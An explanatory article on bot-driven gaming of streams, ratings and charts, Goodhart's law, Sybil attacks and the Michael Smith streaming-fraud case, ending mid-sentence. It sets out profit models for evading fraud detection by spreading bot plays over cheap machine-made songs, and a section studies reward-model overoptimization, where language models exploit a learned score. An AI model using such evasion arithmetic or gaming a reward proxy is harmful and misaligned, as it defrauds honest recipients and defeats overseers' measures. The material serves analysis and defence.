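# Leaderboard gaming by automated accounts and what it teaches about proxy metrics

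## How a count becomes a rank or a payment

Leaderboard gaming by automated accounts is the use of software-run accounts to raise the numbers by which an online platform ranks or pays its participants. Music services count streams, app stores count installs, review sites collect star ratings and forums count votes. The platform then turns the total into a chart position, a recommendation or a sum of money. Anyone who can produce the counted action cheaply can collect the reward without supplying the good song or useful app it was meant for.

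A proxy metric is a number that stands in for something that matters but that nobody can count directly. The thing it stands in for is its target. A stream count's target is roughly how much listeners enjoy the music, and a star rating's is the quality of the product. An automated account, or bot, looks like a person's account, but software operates it.

### From one play to one payment

Spotify is a convenient example for following a single count because it publishes most of its rules and accounted for about a third of the recorded-music industry's streaming revenue in 2023. According to Spotify's *How your streams are counted*, the company logs a stream once a listener has played the song for at least 30 seconds. It counts plays of downloaded music when the listener next goes online, which must happen at least once every 30 days. The 30-second threshold is the same for every track and excludes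 quick skips. It does not distinguish an attentive listener from one who has left the room, and a script can play a track for 30 seconds as easily as a person can.

Next, the platform filters the count. Spotify's *All you need to know about artificial streaming* defines an artificial stream as one that "doesn't reflect genuine user listening intent", including plays by bots and scripts. Logs don't record intent, so anyone looking for artificial streams has to infer it from patterns. The warning signs that Spotify lists for musicians include a sudden spike in plays that soon falls away, and a burst of plays from a place where the artist had no audience before. A song that catches on overnight in a new country can look much the same for its first day or two. Any filter of this sort will therefore let some bot plays through and reject some genuine ones (false positives).

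A stream that Spotify identifies as artificial earns no royalties, does not count toward public totals or charts, and does not help the song in recommendations. The stream can appear in the public count before Spotify rejects it. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* describes a daily cleaning that removes artificial streams from the numbers in the app.

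Spotify pays for the streams that survive by formula rather than at a fixed price per stream. It allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties, of which around four-fifths goes to the owners of recordings and one-fifth to the owners of the underlying compositions. It then divides the money by streamshare, each rightsholder's share of all streams in a given month. An artist with 1% of the streams in a country brings in 1% of the recording royalties that Spotify pays there. If the service earned $3 million from music in a country in one month, about $2 million would go to royalties and $1.6 million of that to recordings, so 1% of the streams would be worth $16,000, whether that 1% was ten thousand plays or ten million. The rightsholder, typically a label or distributor, then pays the artist according to their contract. Since April 2024, Spotify has also left a track out of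 the recording calculation unless it reached 1,000 streams over the preceding year.

An accepted stream also raises the song's public play count and can affect its place in charts and recommendations, so a play is worth more to its recipient than the royalty alone.

### Four kinds of formula

Spotify uses a pro rata pool, a fixed sum that a platform divides among recipients in proportion to their share of all counted activity. A recipient with *s* streams out of a total *S* gets *P* × *s*/*S* from a pool of size *P*. The target is each recording's contribution to what subscribers value in the service. Spotify needs a proxy for this because subscribers pay one fee for everything and never put a price on a particular song. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains that subscription money goes into one large pool. An extra stream for one artist lowers the value of everyone else's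 streams because it increases *S* but not *P*.

Charts of songs and apps commonly rank by recent volume, meaning plays or installs over the last day or week. They are meant to show what people want now. A store can't survey all its customers every day, but it can automatically record each install and when it happened. The short window lets new items overtake old favourites. It also means a thousand installs in one afternoon raise an app's rank far more than a thousand spread over a year.

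An average rating is the sum of the stars divided by the number of ratings, and it is meant to measure how good a typical customer would find a product or seller. A marketplace with millions of listings cannot test them all, so it relies on the minority of buyers who leave a score. The more ratings a product already has, the less a new one moves the average. If a product averages 3.5 stars, five new five-star reviews raise that to 4.0 when it has ten ratings, but add less than a hundredth of a star when it has a thousand.

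Forums and question-and-answer sites often use net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) to measure how useful or interesting the community finds a contribution. A large forum has too many posts for an editor to read and judge, so it uses votes to sort them. In the plain version of the formula, every vote moves the score by one, no matter how carefully the voter read the post.

### How a high rank raises the count

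Platforms show the top of a list to more people than the bottom, and this feeds back into the count. The effect is called *position bias*. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), a paper on recommendation systems, models it as the probability that a user notices an item at a given position. If noticing an item and finding it relevant are independent once the position is fixed, the chance of a click is the product of the two probabilities.

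Suppose that 90% of visitors notice the top slot and 10% notice the twentieth. A song that would appeal to 10% of visitors sits at the top and gets 90 clicks per thousand visitors. Another song would appeal to 20% of visitors, but it sits in twentieth place and gets only 20 clicks per thousand. A chart that ranks by clicks will keep the less appealing song at the top. A recommendation model trained on those clicks will also score that song higher and show it prominently again, so the next round of training data will have the same slant.

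*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) analyzes a mathematical model in which links have a fixed quality and a ranking algorithm sorts them by clicks. The ranking eventually settles, but generally more than one final order is possible. If attention drops steeply with position, lower-quality links are likely to finish above better ones and keep collecting more clicks. Some algorithms correct for this by discounting clicks that result from an item's position. Even then, an advantage can persist if popularity itself makes an item more attractive, as with a social networking app that becomes more useful as more people use it.

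The best evidence that real people behave this way comes from an experiment without bots, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). In it, 14,341 participants listened to and downloaded songs from a set of 48 by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among the people who chose alone, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them at random over a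 grid. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports another experiment, one closer to what a manipulator does. In an online music market with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits and hits looked unpopular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the market as a whole did not stay inverted. If commercial charts work at all like this, bot plays can lead to genuine ones. The filter described earlier would then act too late to undo the whole effect, because removing the bots' streams a week later does not remove the plays of people who found the song on a chart in the meantime.

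### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the problem with rewarded numbers well before streaming existed. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures governments had chosen. In 1975, he told a conference in Sydney that any steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it to control something. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

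Goodhart describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. McIntyre (2000), in a short history of the law, quotes a reference book's plausible explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. When the authorities try to control one category of money, business can move into another.

The version of Goodhart's law most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discussed the auditing of British universities and drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is the number people are told to hit, not the good teaching or low inflation behind it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people gain by raising it. Goodhart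 himself used the verb "tend", which is safer because a stream count that some people game still carries information about what listeners like. Later formal work took up the separate question of how much information a measure loses under pressure.

The slogan leaves out Goodhart's point that the authority setting a target often wants to show success, and may hesitate to act when it perceives that someone is manipulating the outcome. A platform that advertises its growth in plays or users is similarly tempted to tolerate bots, because they inflate those totals too.

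### One operator behind many accounts

The formulas above work as intended only if separate accounts belong to separate participants. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many participants to gain more influence than one participant should have. The term comes from computer security, where Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), applied it to the forging of multiple identities on peer-to-peer networks. These networks guard against a faulty or hostile computer by giving the same task to several machines, but this precaution fails if a single machine answers under all the names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

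A streaming service has a central authority, the company, which issues every account but may not check that each one belongs to a different person. If signing up takes only an email address, one operator can open a thousand accounts. Bots and Sybil attacks usually go together because software makes that many accounts easy to run, but someone who votes by hand from twenty accounts is carrying out a Sybil attack without a bot.

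### Three kinds of capture

A large platform can absorb the harm from small-scale manipulation. Capture occurs when activity that lacks the quality the metric is meant to indicate takes most of the top ranks or a large share of the money. This can happen in three ways.

A *fake audience* is a group of automated accounts that produce the streams, installs, votes or views being counted. Spotify warns musicians about promotion services that use bots to play a client's song repeatedly. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith over a fake-audience scheme on a far larger scale.

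With *mass-produced content*, the audience is real, but the items are machine-made in bulk to attract it. For example, an uploader might generate thousands of sleep music tracks and wait for people to land on them. The supply of bulk uploads is large. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reports that Spotify removed more than 75 million such tracks in twelve months, and the whole catalogue holds well over 100 million. The removal count does not show how much listening the tracks attracted, and it may include uploads meant for bots. Spotify also counts duplicates and artificially short tracks as spam.

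*Automated performance* means that a machine does the counted task, so the score is earned but no longer measures what it used to. For example, an online chess account that plays a chess program's moves wins its games and has a correctly calculated rating, but that rating no longer reflects the account holder's skill.

Of the three kinds of capture, only a fake audience involves false counts. A perfect bot filter would remove it but not the other two, because people really played the sleep music and the chess program really won. To address those, a platform has to change another part of the pipeline, such as which items and players it admits or how its formula pays them.

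## Why a proxy metric fails when it is worth gaming

Goodhart's law predicts that a rewarded measure will tend to drift away from its target, but it doesn't specify how or how far. How it drifts matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may not fix another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. In the paper, a "regulator" selects or intervenes based on a metric; on a ranking site, the regulator is the platform.

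### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect metric is the target plus some error, so picking the highest scores also favors errors that raised the score. The song at the top of a weekly chart is probably good, but it probably had a lucky week too, so such songs are on average less exceptional than their position suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. The problem is fairly mild, though, because a platform that knows how noisy its scores are can discount them, for instance by pulling the rating of a product with three reviews toward the average for all products. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four variants, suggests that this kind of correction may make the regressional variant the easiest to beat.

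In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. For most tracks, plays per listener may be a fair guide to how much people like them. But if one account plays a track 2,000 times in a day, it is more likely that a loop was left running than that the listener loves the track. The relationship may break down because the platform fitted too simple a rule to ordinary data, or because the underlying process changes past some point. As an example of the second cause, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

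*Causal* Goodhart results from the platform's own intervention. Suppose a video site finds that viewers comment most on videos they enjoy, and starts ranking by comments. It then prompts viewers to comment on every video. Comments go up without any increase in enjoyment, and the count now partly reflects who responds to prompts. This happens even though the site's original finding was correct and nobody acted in bad faith.

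*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own, such as bot operators. Sometimes the platform offers them no reward, as when a campaigner buys upvotes because a ranking by votes will bring a post attention. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In other cases the regulator creates the motive by paying for the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Bots that stream songs for royalties fit this pattern. An adversary can also exploit the other three variants, for example by pushing an item into a range where its score means nothing.

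### Why a small minority is enough

A numerical example shows how different noise and manipulation are. Suppose song quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the metric is quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of a high score is its variance divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, which here is one half. The top 1% of songs have an average metric of about 3.8, so their mean quality is about 1.9. Half of their score is luck, but they are still far better than the average song. Stricter selection finds even better songs, since the top one in 10,000 have a mean quality of about 2.8.

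Now suppose manipulators make up 2% of the population, and each has a song of quality 0 and enough bots to bring its metric to 5. Only about one honest song in 5,000 scores higher than that. These songs rank first but make up only 0.02% of the population, so manipulators take the rest of the top 1%, or about 98% of it. The honest songs in the top 1% have a mean quality of 2.7, but the mean for the whole top 1% falls to 0.02 × 2.7, or about 0.05, which is only slightly better than a listener would get by picking songs at random.

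Gaming changes little across the catalogue. The correlation between metric and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.63. If the platform rewarded the top half instead of the top 1%, gaming would lower the mean quality of the winners from 0.56 to 0.55. An analyst who validated the metric on a random sample of songs could reasonably conclude that it still worked.

The damage depends on the number of manipulators per rewarded place and hardly at all on their share of the population. In the example, there are two manipulators for every place in the top 1%. If they made up only 0.5% of the population, they would still take half the places, and the mean quality would be about 1.0. In a catalogue of 100 million songs, manipulating one song in a million is enough to fill a 100-song chart. A pro rata pool is less vulnerable to this because it pays the same rate for every play, so manipulators have to produce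 a tenth of the plays to take a tenth of the money.

### When manipulation pays

The example simply assumed that manipulators could reach a score of 5. Whether anyone bothers depends on the economics. Consider an operator who receives a reward *r* for each counted action. Each automated account performs *n* actions and costs *c* to obtain and run. The platform detects an account with probability *p*, and detection costs the operator *L*, which can include withheld earnings and legal penalties as well as the loss of the account. The expected profit per account is

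*rn* − *c* − *pL*

so manipulation pays when *rn* > *c* + *pL*.

Suppose an account costs $2 and earns 0.2 cents on each of 5,000 actions, or $10 in total. If the platform only withholds the earnings of the accounts it catches, *L* is $10 and the operator profits on average as long as the platform catches fewer than 80% of them. If penalties raise *L* to $40, catching 20% is enough to eliminate the profit. The formula assumes that the operator cares only about the average outcome. An operator who fears prison would quit at a much lower catch rate.

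The terms also affect one another. An account that plays music around the clock earns more but is easier to spot, so *p* rises with *n*. The operator can instead spread the plays over more accounts, at a cost of *c* for each extra one. When accounts are nearly free, the operator can run enough of them that each behaves like a moderately keen listener.

A chart place pays differently because the reward is a lump sum for reaching it. If the place is worth *B* and reaching it takes *G* extra actions, the operator needs *G*/*n* accounts. The attempt is profitable when *B* > (*G*/*n*)(*c* + *pL*), provided the place lasts long enough to be worth *B*. That value includes the genuine plays that a high position attracts, so the operator may accept a loss on every bot play.

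So far, the calculation has ignored which items the accounts play. Platforms watch items as well as accounts. With *A* accounts and *k* items, each item receives *An*/*k* actions, and the chance of detection rises with that number. If each item costs *f* to make and list, the expected profit of the whole operation is

*A*[*rn* − *c* − *p*(*An*/*k*)*L*] − *fk*

where *p*(*An*/*k*) is the chance of detection at that many actions per item. More items mean less risk but a larger bill for making them.

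An operator might run 1,000 of the accounts above, with 5 million plays between them and *L* at $10. If the accounts all play one song, the platform might detect 90% of them, and the operator loses $1,000 before paying for the song. If they spread the plays over 5,000 songs, at 1,000 plays each, detection might fall to 10%. The operator then makes $7,000 before paying for the songs, so the scheme is profitable only if a song costs less than $1.40. That rules out studio recordings, which cost far more, but machine-made tracks may be cheap enough.

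As *f* falls toward zero, the last term disappears, and the operator can keep adding songs until further spreading no longer reduces the risk. Monitoring individual songs for spikes then does little. The platform has to rely on signs from the accounts themselves, such as shared devices or payment details, and the condition becomes *rn* > *c* + *p*₀*L*, where *p*₀ is the chance of detection from those signs alone. A payment threshold limits the spreading. With a minimum of 1,000 streams per song, like Spotify's, 5 million plays in a year can qualify at most 5,000 songs.

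The low cost of each item also explains mass-produced content, whose uploaders need no fake accounts. An item that attracts *v* real plays earns *rv* − *f*. When *f* is close to zero, almost any audience makes an item profitable, including people who click by mistake.

### Why platforms cannot simply count accounts

The account cost *c* depends on how hard it is for one operator to pass as many people. In the networks without a central authority that Douceur analyzed, two members can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by using the same machine for each puzzle in turn. Letting accepted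 members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because once an attacker has enough accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others.

Blocking the attack would require members to have nearly equal resources and to take their tests simultaneously. Any vouching scheme would also have to demand more vouchers than there are faulty members in the whole system. Douceur called these assumptions unrealistic. A website whose users sign up on different days and solve a puzzle each time does not test them simultaneously. The puzzles still raise *c*, which may be enough when the reward is small. A commercial platform can also check identities itself.

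Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot make fake accounts useless. A reputation function takes a record of who trusts whom and gives every member a score. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on the names of the accounts. It is Sybil-proof for rankings if no member can overtake another by creating extra accounts. No symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof in this sense, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, adds that the result holds even if an attacker may create only one extra account. PageRank, the link-counting formula that Google used to rank web pages, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

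Suppose an attacker copies the entire network with fake accounts, reproducing the pattern of trust among its members. A symmetric function scores accounts only by their position in that pattern, so it must give the best-placed fake the same score as the genuine member it copies.

The theorem assumes that accounts are free, that their owner can invent any links among them and that the function uses no other information, so it doesn't cover a platform that charges for accounts or checks payment cards. A platform can also avoid the theorem's result by giving up symmetry and measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as an account it knows to be honest. The max-flow method treats each expression of trust as a pipe of limited capacity and scores an account by how much can flow to it from the starting point. Fake accounts can add pipes of any capacity among themselves, but whatever reaches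 them must first pass through the trust that real members have given the attacker.

According to Loiseau, max-flow stops members from using fakes to raise their own scores but does not fully protect the ranking, because a member who stands between the starting point and a rival can still cut the flow to the rival. PathRank, which relies on the best single path from the starting point, prevents both kinds of manipulation. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies max-flow as safe on both counts, but warns that a thousand fakes can each have a score as high as the attacker's. If a service gives something to every account above a certain score, the attacker can collect it a thousand times.

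Measuring trust from a starting point also disadvantages honest newcomers, who get no score if nobody near that point knows them. A public chart also needs someone to choose a starting point for everybody. These problems may be one reason that platforms have preferred less principled protection. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observed that many vulnerable systems relied on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about malicious users, and proposed an alternative with a provable guarantee.

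### Overoptimizing a learned score

A proxy metric can also fail under pressure when nobody is trying to game it. Some of the most careful measurements of this come from training language models. Developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model to give answers that score highly. The reward model's score is the proxy metric, and people's real preferences are the target.

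Gao and colleagues studied the process in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. One method was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

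With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score followed *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where *α* describes the early gain and *β* describes how quickly that gain is lost. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped.

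Noise like that in the top-1% example cannot produce such a curve, because there a higher metric always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect adversarial effects, since their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

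Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these methods too, and correcting for answer length did not fix the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the data behind a proxy limits what optimizing it can achieve. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4.

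Whether a proxy becomes useless also depends on the kind of error it contains. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are very rare (as with a bell curve), with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, pushing the proxy harder keeps improving the true value. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true value, an extremely high score is almost always due to one enormous error, so selecting ever higher scores eventually does no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds an even worse outcome when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's. In that case, the metric and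 the target are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. However, they doubted that error and true value are independent in practice. Heavy tails are a greater concern for platform counts. One bot operator can add millions of plays in a day, many more than a single person could, so a chart open to bots can contain errors far larger than any difference in taste would produce.

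### When proxies survive

Many proxies work well for years despite heavy use, which is a fair objection to the popular version of Goodhart's law. Language models trained on imperfect reward models became useful products, and the best-selling book in a category is seldom a fake. In the top-1% example without manipulators, the metric was half noise and still picked out excellent songs.

In theory, noise does little lasting harm if extreme errors are rare and unrelated to quality. Manipulation stays marginal if *rn* is less than *c* + *pL*, which is likely when the reward is small or accounts are expensive. A proxy is also safer if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the target. For example, a chess player can hardly gain rating points in a supervised tournament except by playing better, but someone playing online can consult a chess program.

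Optimizing the proxy less also helps, because the early part of the optimization was almost entirely beneficial on Gao and colleagues' curves. Updating the proxy with new judgments as behaviour changes helps too. Under simplifying assumptions that they did not test, they calculated that splitting the same optimization into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add *βd* log *k* to the final gold score.

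Most of these protections depend on costs outside the metric. A royalty formula that was safe when every song needed a studio can become profitable to game once software makes songs for pennies, even if the formula hasn't changed.

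## Fake listeners and shared music royalties

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a fake-audience scheme from 2017 to 2024 and used cheap computer-generated songs to expand it. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an 18-page indictment, quotes at length from emails in which Smith discussed the numbers. No trial tested the allegations because Smith pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, but much of the evidence is in Smith's own words.

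### Who pays for a false stream

The money came from two pro rata pools, one for songwriters and one for performers. Rights organizations divide the songwriters' pool. One is the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects royalties for digital copies of songs under a 2018 US law. Streaming services pay out the performers' pool through record companies and distributors. Smith came to own all the rights to most of the songs the bots played, so a single fake stream could draw on both pools.

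Suppose a platform divides $1 million among 200 million real streams, so each earns half a cent. If an operator adds 10 million fake streams, the platform still pays out $1 million, but each stream earns only about 0.476 cents. The operator collects $47,619, and a musician with 100,000 real streams gets $476 instead of $500. In general, adding *F* fake streams to *H* real ones reduces every honest recipient's income by the same fraction, *F*/(*H* + *F*), so the biggest stars lose the most dollars.

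Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. The lawyers may have been nearly right about any one musician, whose loss was probably too small to notice on a royalty statement. But together these losses equal what the operator takes, minus the small amount that the bots' subscription fees add to the pool.

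The formula is easy to exploit because a subscriber pays a flat fee, but the subscriber's account directs more money with every play. An account that plays 636 songs a day directs about 20 times as much money as a person who plays 32, even if both pay the same. Dividing each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played would close this gap. An opinion piece, Hypebot's *Apple Music has flagged 2B fraudulent streams*, calls manipulation "a predictable consequence" of the payment model and adds that scale matters to a fraudster, not sophistication. Smith's emails support the first claim better than the second, because he could operate on a large scale only by hiding it.

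### Accounts, playback and collection

Prosecutors divided the scheme into three stages. In the first, Smith created the accounts. He bought email addresses in bulk, often in invented names, and paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the details for each sign-up. He told one helper in May 2017 to "make up names and addresses". He typically bought family plans, which cost less per person than individual subscriptions. To make the payments look unrelated, he got debit cards from a company that supplies them for employees, and claimed the made-up subscribers were his employees. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

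In the second stage, Smith ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, where simple scripts kept the songs playing. In the third, he collected the royalties and spent some of them on more accounts. Between about 2020 and 2023, he loaded $1.3 million of royalties onto the debit cards.

On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the operation. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, for a total of 1,040. Each bot account could play about 636 songs a day, and he estimated the average royalty at half a cent.

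1,040 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

That comes to $99,216 in a 30-day month and $1,207,128 in a year. These figures were estimates of what the accounts could earn, not a record of payments, but they were realistic. In June 2019, Smith told two partners that the streams were earning about $110,000 a month.

An account that plays 636 songs in 24 hours starts a new one about every 2 minutes and 16 seconds. If each play counted as a stream after 30 seconds, as on Spotify, the account could have logged up to 2,880 streams a day. Prosecutors don't explain the lower number, but playing songs for longer would have looked more like real listening.

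Each account brought in $3.18 a day, or $95.40 in a 30-day month, far more than a subscription costs. If a family plan with six members cost $15 a month, each seat would cost $2.50, and an account would earn that back in less than a day. Even an individual subscription at $15 would break even in five days. The $1.3 million on the debit cards is a rough guide to Smith's actual costs. It is about 11% of the $12 million he later said his music had earned since 2019, although the periods don't match exactly and he had other expenses.

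### Why the scheme ran short of songs

With margins like these, the risk of detection limited the scheme much more than the cost of accounts. Smith knew that platforms watched for unusual activity on individual songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down", he wrote in May 2019. The number of plays the bots could safely generate therefore depended on the number of songs. The table shows the 661,440 daily streams from the 2017 email spread over catalogues of different sizes.

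| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day | Plays per song in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,144 | 1,984,320 |
| 1,000 | 661 | 19,843 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 1,984 |

Spreading fake plays over 10,000 songs gives each song about as many plays as a minor track by a musician with a small following, whereas putting them all on ten songs would make an unknown artist appear to have ten hits at once.

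Prosecutors wrote that if Smith spread a billion streams over tens of thousands of songs, each would be played only "a couple of times." The arithmetic is wrong, since a billion streams over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each. Spreading the streams could still hide the fraud, because 20,000 plays over a year is only 55 a day. Spotify's later minimum of 1,000 streams a year would have been little protection, since a song with 66 plays a day passes it in 16 days.

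Smith's own catalogue was much too small for this. He first used the songs of a music publicist, then tried selling bot plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither gave him enough songs. In October 2018, he told two partners that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In December he wrote that they needed the songs quickly to get around the platforms' anti-fraud policies.

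In 2018, Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, and that October the bots played the company's songs hundreds of thousands of times as a trial. "We've proved the model works", the promoter wrote. Under a contract dated February 2019, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month and give Smith full ownership of them. In return it would receive $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater.

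At the minimum payment of $2,000, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. At revenue of $110,000 a month, the 15% share would be $16,500, or between $1.65 and $16.50 a song. Smith's email of June 2019 put the actual share at 10% for the company's chief executive and 10% for the promoter. The terms suited the scheme because, beyond the minimum, Smith paid only out of royalties the songs had already earned. He could afford to upload far more songs than he needed on any given day. In the same email he asked for another 10,000 to "spread this out more", and he eventually received hundreds of thousands.

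The songs were meant to hide the bots, so nobody had to enjoy them. In March 2019, the chief executive told Smith, "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist "Calm Baseball".

### Five years of warnings

Companies in the royalty chain noticed Smith early. On March 6, 2018, a distributor in Manhattan told him that one of his songs fit the usual criteria for streaming abuse. He replied that he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud" and asked the distributor to release the song anyway. In October, the distributor told him that several stores had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal. He began testing the AI songs that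 month.

In March 2019, a streaming platform told a second distributor that it believed Smith had committed streaming fraud. Smith denied it to the distributor and then to the platform. He demanded proof, accused the platform of slander and complained that it had withheld his money. He also said he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". Three months later, he reported earning $110,000 a month.

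The indictment mentions no further warning until 2023. On March 3 of that year, Smith assured a distributor in Florida that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. In March and April, the MLC stopped paying him and confronted him about the fraud. His representatives replied that he was the "human" author of all his works and that the promoters he used also worked for the major labels.

Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) cites a Justice Department figure that bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music alone in April 2023. That was roughly nine times as many streams as Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had on the service that month. At the 2017 rate of 636 plays per account per day, it would have taken about 4,240 accounts.

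The early warnings failed partly because the penalties fell on songs and releases, which Smith could replace. He was getting thousands of new songs a week and could take them to another distributor, so removal hurt him less than it would hurt a musician who had spent a year on an album. The platform's complaint in 2019 led to an argument over two albums. Unless a platform also found the bot accounts, they could be used to stream other songs.

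Smith's denials were also hard to tell from honest ones, because a musician whose promoter had secretly used bots would have demanded evidence in much the same words. Showing Smith the evidence might have taught him what to avoid next time, and banning everyone under suspicion would have punished some honest musicians.

The MLC was probably in a better position to see the whole scheme. It collects money from many platforms and pays it to songwriters, so thousands of invented artist names could still lead to one payee. Prosecutors don't describe what alerted it, but presumably it was the size of the catalogue, because one of Smith's representatives had to explain to an MLC employee how he could "compose and record music so quickly". Spreading plays over more songs made each song less suspicious, but it also made Smith look impossibly productive.

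In terms of the profit condition, the companies caught Smith repeatedly, but he lost little as a result. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encouraged this kind of fraud. The criminal charges came six and a half years after the first warning.

### The sentence and the money

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. He pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy on March 19, 2026. On October 6, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Stereogum reports that he also faces two years of supervised release and must forfeit $8,091,843.64.

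The sentence was well below the five-year maximum. After the plea, the magazine Complex had reported an expected range of 46 to 57 months, and prosecutors asked for nearly four years. Smith's lawyers wanted no prison time and argued that the publicity was already a deterrent. Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted. Forfeiture only takes back the proceeds, so the prison sentence is what deters other operators.

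Reports of the case give three different totals for the money:

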